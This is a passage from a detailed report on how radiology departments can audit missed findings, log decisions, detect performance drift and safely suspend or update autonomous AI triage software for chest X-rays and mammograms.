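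The upper limit is also not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate in later calculations can backfire, and they recommend combining the sample with what is already known. For example, a department might count Storey's result at a tenth of its weight because its own patients and scanners differ, which gives 3.1 misses in 1,242 films. Adding 600 local films with no misses brings the rate to 3.1 in 1,842, or 0.17%, which is about 20 misses a year. The department should state that the choice of a tenth is a judgement. The estimate of 20 is suitable for planning, but a pass mark should still use the upper limit, because an optimistic assumption could otherwise get poor software approved.

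Departments can combine samples from different years or sites only if the software version, threshold and type of patient are the same. Software updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received them. A hospital that rereads 50 films a month needs two years to reach 1,200, and an update after 18 months would leave it with 900 films from the old version.

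### What stratified sampling adds

Stratified sampling divides the AI-negative cases into groups and samples some more heavily than others. Suppose the 2,000 films with scores closest to the threshold contain 20 of the year's 30 misses, and the other 10,000 films contain 10. The table compares three ways to allocate 600 rereadings. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated and true yearly number of misses.

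| Near-threshold films reread | Other films reread | Misses expected | Chance of finding none | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 1.5 | 22% | 24 |
| 230 | 370 | 2.7 | 7% | 21 |
| 400 | 200 | 4.2 | 1.5% | 24 |

Reading 400 near-threshold films finds nearly three times as many misses as proportional sampling, which gives the department more errors to learn from. But the estimate of the yearly total is no more precise, because each of the 200 other films represents 50. Even if none of those 200 contains a miss, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 150 misses among the 10,000 films they represent. The middle option finds more misses than proportional sampling and also gives a more precise estimate. A department that doesn't yet know where its misses lie should start close to proportional sampling and adjust after a year.

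Auditors must weight the results. If they find four misses among 400 near-threshold films and none among the other 200, each miss represents five, so the estimate is 20 a year. Treating the sample as random would give four in 600, or 80 a year. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* describes the same problem in health records research. Sampling records by an algorithm's result saves effort but biases the algorithm's estimated sensitivity unless the analysis accounts for the sampling.

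### What the log must hold

When an audit finds a miss, the department needs to reconstruct how the film was handled, possibly years earlier. It cannot rely on the current settings, because the threshold or queue rule may have changed since.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Image and examination identifiers | Which images did the software analyse, and were any missing? |
| Software version, score and threshold at the time | Was the result a clear negative or a near miss? |
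| Result status, including "no valid result" | Did the software analyse the film at all? |
| Original urgency, changed urgency, and the rule or person responsible | Did the software delay the film? |
| Output displayed, such as a label or heat map | What could the reader see? |
| Who opened the images, in which viewing software, and who signed | Did the signatory look at the film? |
| Times of exposure, analysis, display, opening, sign-off and delivery | Did the reader see the output before or after forming an opinion? |
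| Overrides, with reasons | Did anyone disagree, and what happened next? |

Nobody should be able to edit log entries, and a correction should appear as a new entry. All the systems need synchronised clocks, because a difference of a few minutes can reverse the apparent order of display and sign-off. The hospital also has to keep the log for longer than the linkage takes, because if it deletes the log after a year, staff can't use it to investigate a cancer diagnosed in the third year.

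Technical standards for sharing results don't require all this. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) requires the examination number, result, model, software version and date of analysis for each AI result sent to the college's registry, but not the threshold, change of urgency, viewer or override. That is reasonable for comparing products across hospitals, but too little for reconstructing one patient's case.

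### Classifying a miss by cause

The department should assign a cause to each miss, because the remedy depends on it. Ren and colleagues sorted device problems using the coding system of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The last column lists the IMDRF codes that seem closest.

| Cause | Evidence | Remedy | Closest IMDRF code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Suitable film, score far below the threshold | Manufacturer investigates; the department may exclude that finding or patient group | Output (A09) |
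| Threshold | Score just below the threshold | Protocol owner reviews the operating point | Usage (A23), or output (A09) for a vendor default |
| Scope | Excluded patient, view or finding | Correct the routing rules or the staff's understanding of the product | Usage (A23) |
| Integration | Missing image, wrong patient, or a blank result shown as negative | IT staff and suppliers repair the connection and check other cases | Communication (A13) |
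| Human reliance | The reader or referrer dropped a concern after seeing the result | Change the display, workload or training | Human-device interface (A22) or usage (A23) |

Many misses have more than one cause. Suppose a patient with an urgent request has a tumour, which the software scores at 0.14, just below the threshold of 0.15. The worklist lowers the film to routine, which the protocol forbids. A radiologist then opens it, sees the label "normal" and signs after six seconds. The threshold, the worklist integration and the radiologist's reliance on the label all contributed, and the department should record all three. If the log held only "negative", the reviewers would probably blame the software alone.

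They should also keep investigating after finding human error. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems were recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. Their statistical model also linked usage problems to recalls, though with wide uncertainty. If several readers make the same mistake with a product, its design is probably part of the cause.

Babic and colleagues describe a patient who had a negative result from software that assesses blood flow to the heart, then developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer reported an injury but traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake, not to the software. Babic and colleagues consider the report misclassified, but it seems justified, provided it states the cause. The US rules they describe list user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, and the patient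 received a wrong result from the product as people actually used it.

### Grading harm and comparing with human readers

Each miss needs two grades. The first is for the finding, based on the response it required, and uses the scale from the silent trial. The second is for the harm to the patient, from none through delay and extra treatment to death. For example, a missed pneumothorax that the GP suspected an hour later is a critical finding that did no harm. A missed nodule may look minor until the patient returns with advanced cancer. A clinician who was not involved in the case should grade the harm, and again after a year, when more is known.

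The department also needs to know the radiologists' miss rate, or it will judge the software against perfection. The comparison has to use the same films, the same definition of a miss and the same auditors. Comparing the software's miss rate on films it called normal with radiologists' miss rate on all the films they reported as normal would be unfair to the radiologists, because their normal reports include harder films that the software flagged.

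The decision to close AI-negative cases without review should depend on how many of the software's misses a human reader would have caught. For lung cancer in LungIMPACT, readers would have caught 22 of 55 (40%), which is substantial but incomplete protection. The software called 55 films normal among all 558 people with lung cancer, while the readers called 86 normal. This comparison favours the software but leaves out false alarms, which matter because a system that flagged every film would have missed no cancers.

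Few departments can make a precise comparison alone. Distinguishing a miss rate of 0.25% from one of 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 9,400 films in each group. Having the radiologist and the software assess the same films reduces the number needed, and hospitals can pool their results.

### Reporting to the manufacturer and the regulator

Hospitals should report every significant miss to the manufacturer, which may be the only party that can connect similar errors at different hospitals. They should call the same day about a critical miss or a fault that could affect many patients. Other misses can go in a quarterly summary that gives the number of AI-negative films, the number reread and the number of misses found, broken down by software version and threshold. The summary can reveal a high miss rate that separate incident reports would not.

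Requirements for reporting to a regulator vary by country. US rules set a deadline of 30 days for most reportable events and five days for some that need urgent remedial action. Reporting is voluntary for individual US clinicians and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026). A missed cancer may not clearly count as a malfunction if the software performed within its stated accuracy. A hospital should still report the miss if the patient was seriously harmed or the audit shows more misses than the label implies.

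Many reports are close to useless because they lack basic details. In those that Babic and colleagues examined, the location of the event was always missing, the date was missing in 32%, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. The hospital should supply these details along with the software version, threshold, cause and harm grade, all of which its own log and audit can provide.

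Hospitals cannot easily learn from one another's reports. Ong and colleagues examined 20 regulatory databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices used AI, and regulators typically kept approvals, adverse events and recalls in separate systems. The European Union's central database, EUDAMED, did not yet publish incidents, so each country kept its own records. The reviewers tried to sort adverse event reports with language software, but the software was not accurate enough. A hospital choosing a product should therefore ask the manufacturer for its list of complaints and corrective actions, and require continued disclosure in the contract.

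### What a national registry can add

Registries can supply the denominator that incident databases lack. The American College of Radiology launched one, Assess-AI, at the 2024 RSNA meeting. When Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* described it, only four health systems were fully live and dozens more were preparing to join. The college's *Assess-AI FAQs* lists fees of $1,500 to $12,500 depending on practice size, plus $500 for organisations new to its registries.

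Each hospital sends the registry the software's results, details of the examination and the radiologist's report, with patients' identities removed. A language model then answers a question about the report, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the skull, and the registry compares the answer with the software's result. The college calls the model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it, and acknowledges that language models can invent findings.

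The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) explains how a hospital can compare its agreement rate with the national rate for the same product and finding. This comparison could show that a product performs worse at one hospital than elsewhere, which no hospital could discover alone. If disagreements increase, staff can trace them to the original cases inside the hospital's own network.

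Overall agreement is a poor measure of missed disease. If the software calls 20% of films normal and the miss rate among them doubles from 0.25% to 0.5%, agreement across all films falls by only 0.05 percentage points, so the hospital has to examine disagreements about those films separately. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) names a dozen specific uses, including pneumothorax, bleeding in the skull and misplaced tubes, but not sorting chest X-rays into normal and abnormal.

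Assess-AI also depends on a human report. It accepts only final reports, and no radiologist has written one for a film that software closed unread. If a hospital submitted the software's own normal report instead, the registry could record perfect agreement because it would be comparing the software with itself. For unread films, a hospital has to rely on rereading a random sample itself and linking films to later diagnoses.

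## Monitoring the software and returning to full human reading

Drift is a change in the software's performance over time as equipment, patients or workflow change. An engineer can change a scanner's image processing in an afternoon, which may change the software's results, but an audit of AI-negative cases can take a year to detect a problem. A department therefore needs faster signals than its audits provide to catch drift early, and a way to return every examination to a human reader.

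Many departments have neither. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice. It also notes that few reports of practical experience exist. Nobody has a good estimate of how common drift is in clinical imaging.

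### Equipment changes that altered the results

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI product on three years of stored mammograms from a breast screening service in north-east Scotland. The images came from five machines of the same model. With a threshold chosen for the site, the AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month while the machines ran version 1.7 of their own software, and 24% to 39% after an upgrade to version 1.8. The AI had not changed, and the human readers' recall rate stayed about the same. The team traced the increase to the upgrade by looking through the image headers.

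At the manufacturer's standard threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of women over the whole period. The Royal College of Radiologists wrongly attributes this figure to this upgrade, which it describes as tripling recalls to nearly half of all studies.

The remedy was to use a threshold of 0.27 for images from the old version and 0.43 for images from the new one. Only four of the five machines were upgraded, and at different times, so a single new threshold for the whole site would have caused the opposite error. Images from the machine still on the old version would have needed a much higher score to count as AI-positive, and more cancers would have passed as normal. Mixed versions are common. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data on 498 UK machines and found up to seven software versions in use on a single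 model. They also attribute the Scottish problem to version 1.10, not 1.8. This discrepancy is a good reason to copy the version from the image header instead of relying on memory.

A change of equipment can also lower the scores, and staff are less likely to notice this. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one threshold to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. The AI flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machine and 5.0% from the Philips, although radiologists found cancer at similar rates on both. Its sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens and 65.7% on the Philips. If a clinic had replaced the Siemens with the Philips, the AI would have flagged almost four-fifths fewer mammograms and missed about a third of the cancers. The Philips sensitivity is based on only 35 cancers, but the difference in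 scores is not in doubt.

### What each signal can reveal, and how soon

| Signal | Available within | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed analyses | Hours | A broken connection, or a machine or image format the software does not support | Wrong results on images the software accepts |
| Scanner and software versions | Hours | A change that may affect results, before many patients are affected | Whether accuracy has changed |
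| AI-negative share | A day | A large shift in scores or in the mix of patients | A small loss of sensitivity |
| Score distribution | Days to a month | Shifts that leave the AI-negative share unchanged | Whether the software or the patients changed |
| Discordance with human reports | Weeks | Findings the software misses and readers see | Disease that both miss, and anything in unread cases |
| Recall rate | Weeks | A threshold that is too high or too low | Which patients the software is missing |
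| Rereading samples | Months | The miss rate among unread cases | Rare misses, if the sample is small |
| Interval cancers and cancers at the next screen | One to three years | Disease that everyone missed | Anything recent |

A department monitors the score distribution by comparing each month's scores with a reference set. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, did this for 36,581 results from four US centres. They counted how many cases received each score from 1 to 10 and correlated those counts with the reference counts. A correlation below 0.95 calls for an investigation. When they deliberately used a reference from the wrong make of machine, the correlation at one centre fell from 0.998 to 0.374. They also measured how far the scores had moved, because a shift from high scores to low ones could hide cancers.

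All four investigators worked for the software's developer. They concluded that it behaved as expected everywhere, but the lowest monthly correlation at one centre was 0.923, which would count as a deviation under their own rule. Such a limit is useful only if someone investigates when results fall outside it.

Recall rates take a little longer to check. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's software silently at two London services, with thresholds based on mammograms from about 2016. After two weeks, the AI's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team wanted a gap of no more than two percentage points. New thresholds achieved this at the first service, at 6.7% versus 4.7%, but the second was still at 10% versus 4.7%. Rates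 varied so much from week to week that the team considers drift hard to detect in screening, where cancer is rare. Differences between groups of patients take even longer to check, since the team estimates that a reliable check needs 10,000 to 15,000 examinations in each group.

### A control chart for the AI-negative share

A control chart plots a daily count against limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. A count outside those limits suggests a specific cause, such as a new scanner. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* calls this "special-cause" variation.

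Suppose a department takes 200 chest X-rays a day and the software normally classifies 20% of them as negative. The expected daily count of negatives is 200 × 0.20 = 40, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.20 × 0.80), or about 5.7. Limits set three standard deviations below and above the expected count are therefore about 23 and 57. Chance alone should produce a count outside these limits about once a year.

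If a scanner change raises the AI-negative share to 35%, the expected count becomes 70, and the chart has about a 97% chance of raising the alarm on the first day. If the change affects only one machine, which takes 40 of the 200 films, the department's expected total rises only to 46, and the chart would take more than a month, on average, to detect the change. A separate chart for that machine would take about three days. The limits also have to be adjusted for each day's volume and mix of patients, since a quiet Sunday of mostly inpatient films is not comparable with a Monday.

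A modest loss of sensitivity is much harder to detect. Suppose 94 of the 200 films are abnormal, roughly the proportion in the trial by Storey and colleagues. At 97% sensitivity, the software misses 2.8 of them a day, and at 95% it misses 4.7. The AI-negative count rises from 40 to about 42, well inside the limits, although missed abnormalities increase by two-thirds.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from day to day. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends it for gradual changes. The department could subtract 41 from each day's count and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. With an alarm at 50, the chart would detect the loss after about six weeks on average, by which time about 85 more abnormal films would have passed as negative. It would also raise a false alarm roughly every 16 months.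 The chart cannot distinguish a worse product from healthier patients, because the count would rise by the same amount if six fewer patients a day had an abnormal film.

Human reports are a better signal. If radiologists still read every film, the number of AI-negative films with an abnormal report would rise from about 39 to 66 in two weeks, above a three-standard-deviation limit of about 58. As Nash and colleagues point out, this signal largely disappears when the software closes cases unread. The service then loses its best early warning of missed disease just as it starts to depend on one. Having radiologists reread a random 5% of the closed films would do little to restore it, because the count would rise only from two to three.

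### Vara's ATMON

The main current attempt at this is ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), which supervises Vara's certified product for reporting normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. According to Vara, ATMON monitors each site's operating point, changes in mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If the signals go outside defined limits, it returns the site to full radiologist reading. Vara also offers ATMON to customers who do not use autonomous reporting, according to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), an investor's copy of the press release.

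All of these descriptions come from the company. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) goes further and says the system ensures that the AI "always returns an accurate reading", which no monitoring system can do. The independent evidence is narrower. A notified body certified the product, and the published PRAIM study tested Vara's AI in a programme where two radiologists read every mammogram. PRAIM did not test whether ATMON detects drift or whether a site can safely switch back. The company cites seven years of monitoring, beginning in 2019, but radiologists were reading the mammograms throughout that time.

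Neither Vara's post nor the press release gives the limits, the statistical method, the number of past alarms or the share that were false. Neither explains what happens to mammograms that the software has already reported as normal, or the conditions for resuming autonomous reporting. The degree of automation is also a little unclear, because Vara writes both that ATMON "reverts a site" to full reading and that it alerts radiologists when to take back control. A programme considering the product should get the answers in writing and test them before any mammogram goes unread by a human, for example by running images with altered processing through the system in silent mode.

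The list of signals is sensible, but cancer detection is slow to reveal a fault. PRAIM's 12 sites screened about 1,900 women each a month, and at 6.7 cancers per 1,000, a site would find about 13 cancers a month. If the AI caused the site to miss half of these, the fall in detected cancers would exceed three standard deviations after about three months. If it caused the site to miss a tenth, reaching that threshold would take about six years. Pooling the 12 sites would shorten the six years to six months, provided the same fault affected them all. ATMON's protection against gradual drift at one site must therefore depend mostly on the daily signals, which do not measure missed cancers directly.

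### Stopping the software

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for warning and stopping. The values below are suggestions for the example department, not published standards.

| Signal | Investigate the same day | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI-negative share | Outside 29 to 51 on two days running | Outside 23 to 57 |
| Failed analyses | Twice the usual rate | One in ten films, or any failure that appears as a negative result |
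| Scanner or AI version | A planned change is due | An unapproved version is running |
| AI-negative films with abnormal reports | Above two standard deviations | Above three standard deviations |
| Critical miss | Any | A cause that could affect other patients |

Any radiologist, reporting radiographer or medical physicist on duty should be able to stop the software, and IT staff should be able to do so at night. Only the protocol's owner, with the governing group's approval, should be able to restart it. Stopping the software adds little work in this example, since reading the 40 AI-negative films takes about 80 minutes a day at two minutes each. The department can therefore stop it first and investigate afterwards, even if some alarms turn out to be false.

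The department can sometimes suspend only part of the system. If only one scanner has changed, it can exclude that scanner. If the AI-negative results are in doubt, it can stop using them to delay or close cases and keep the alerts for AI-positive films running. The off switch has to work in the hospital's own worklist, because the supplier may be unreachable at weekends. Staff should test the switch at least once a year.

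### Queued and recently closed cases

Once the software stops and the worklist returns to its earlier order, some films it had moved back may already be overdue and should be read first. IT staff also have to hold any automated normal reports that have not yet reached a GP or patient.

Films that the software closed before the alarm are harder to deal with. If a scanner upgrade caused the fault, the look-back should start on the day of the upgrade. If the change was gradual, the last day the CUSUM was at zero is a reasonable estimate of when it began. That estimate can be wrong by weeks, so a cautious department would go back to its last satisfactory audit sample. If the log does not show when the software last worked properly, the look-back has to cover everything since the silent trial.

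Suppose nobody looked at the chart for six weeks after the scanner change. At 70 AI-negative films a day, the department would have 2,940 to reread, which would take about 98 hours. If it had stored the scores, it could first reread the roughly 1,260 films that a corrected threshold would have flagged, starting with patients who had worrying symptoms. That would take 42 hours. Someone still needs to read the remaining films that the software closed, because a corrected threshold may not catch everything the software missed. If a radiologist has already read and signed the films, rereading a random sample may be enough to show whether the false "normal" results influenced the reports. If a reread changes a result, the department follows the procedure for reopening a case.

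### Reserve reading capacity

Returning to full human reading requires enough readers to do the extra work. If the software saves a share *s* of the readings, suspending it increases the readers' workload by a fraction *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). The table applies this to breast screening.

| Programme or study | Readings saved | Increase in readings after suspension |
|---|---|---|
| GEMINI, UK | up to 31% | up to 45% |
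| One Danish region, routine use | 33.5% | 50% |
| MASAI, Sweden | 44% | 79% |
| AITIC, Spain | 63.6% | 175% |

The first two savings come from *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which reports the GEMINI study, and the last comes from ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. If a programme had cut its staff in line with AITIC's saving, the remaining staff would have to do almost three times as many readings as soon as it suspended the software. A backlog would build up, and managers would be under pressure to switch the software back on before anyone had found the fault.

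A suspension can also last for months. The developer in the study by Warren and colleagues used 10,000 cases from each centre to set the operating point, and an average-sized PRAIM site would need more than five months to screen that many women. Kelly's team reset its thresholds after two weeks, but it relied on recall rates and had too few cancers to measure sensitivity precisely.

Before a programme lets any readers go, it should work out how long it could run without the software. It can keep a reserve by agreeing extra sessions with its own staff, sharing readers with neighbouring services or contracting an outside reporting company. However, neighbouring services that use the same product may need their readers at the same time. The programme should also decide in advance which work can wait. Postponing some screening invitations for a few weeks is usually safer than rushing the reading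 of mammograms from women who have already attended.

Readers also need practice with normal images. One day of full human reading a month would provide this practice, test the switch and produce an unselected set of AI-negative cases for the audit. It would give up about 5% of the time saved.

### Restarting

Before restarting the software, the department should identify the cause of the problem, run a new silent trial on examinations made since the change, and apply the original pass mark.

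Adjusting the threshold until the AI-negative share returns to normal may not fix the software. In Blum's study, a different threshold raised the share of Philips mammograms the AI flagged from 5.0% to 8.4%, but its sensitivity rose only from 65.7% to 77.1%, compared with 94.3% for the radiologists. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may have to be used without the software. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to correct moderate drift, but think that a large change in the images may require the manufacturer to retrain the model.

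A gradual restart limits the harm if the department was wrong about the cause of the fault. The department can first turn on alerts for AI-positive films, then allow any permitted delay of AI-negative films, and last, where the law allows it, resume closing cases. Until the look-back is complete, it should not close any type of case in which it is still finding misses.

### Software updates and change control plans

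An AI update can improve average results but worsen them for some patients. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, the product used in MASAI, on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The proportion with a low-risk score of 1 to 7 hardly changed, from 68.1% to 68.4%, so a control chart of that proportion would not have revealed a difference between the versions. Yet the number of cancers found by radiologists in that group fell from 32 to 10, so leaving low-risk mammograms unread would have missed far fewer cancers with the newer version.

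The new software version raised 58 of the 737 cancers found at screening to the highest score, 10, and lowered 11 from it. Both radiologists had independently scored three of those 11 mammograms as suspicious. Among 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell from it. A site that sends only mammograms scored 10 to a second reader would therefore select different women after the update, even though the number of second readings stayed about the same.

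In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on a predetermined change control plan with the FDA before updating its software. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. An update that stays within the plan needs no new submission, so manufacturers can correct known faults sooner. However, the tests in the plan do not show how the new version performs on a particular hospital's scanners or with its queue rules. The hospital should ask for the plan, require notice of each update in the contract and refuse automatic installation. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that logs the model version with every analysis, which an audit requires.

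Retesting can start with stored cases. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* presents test sets from PERFORMS, a scheme that assesses NHS breast screening readers, as a pragmatic alternative to a clinical trial for each update. A fixed set lets the hospital compare two versions directly within days, but it cannot reveal a problem with a scanner that produced none of its images. The hospital should therefore also run the new version silently on its own recent examinations, and keep using the old version until the new one has passed.

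Scanner upgrades need the same care. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that a hospital sometimes cannot reverse an upgrade, and that manufacturers do not always document every change. The safest course is to upgrade one machine first, have people read all its images, and compare its scores with those from the other machines before upgrading the rest.
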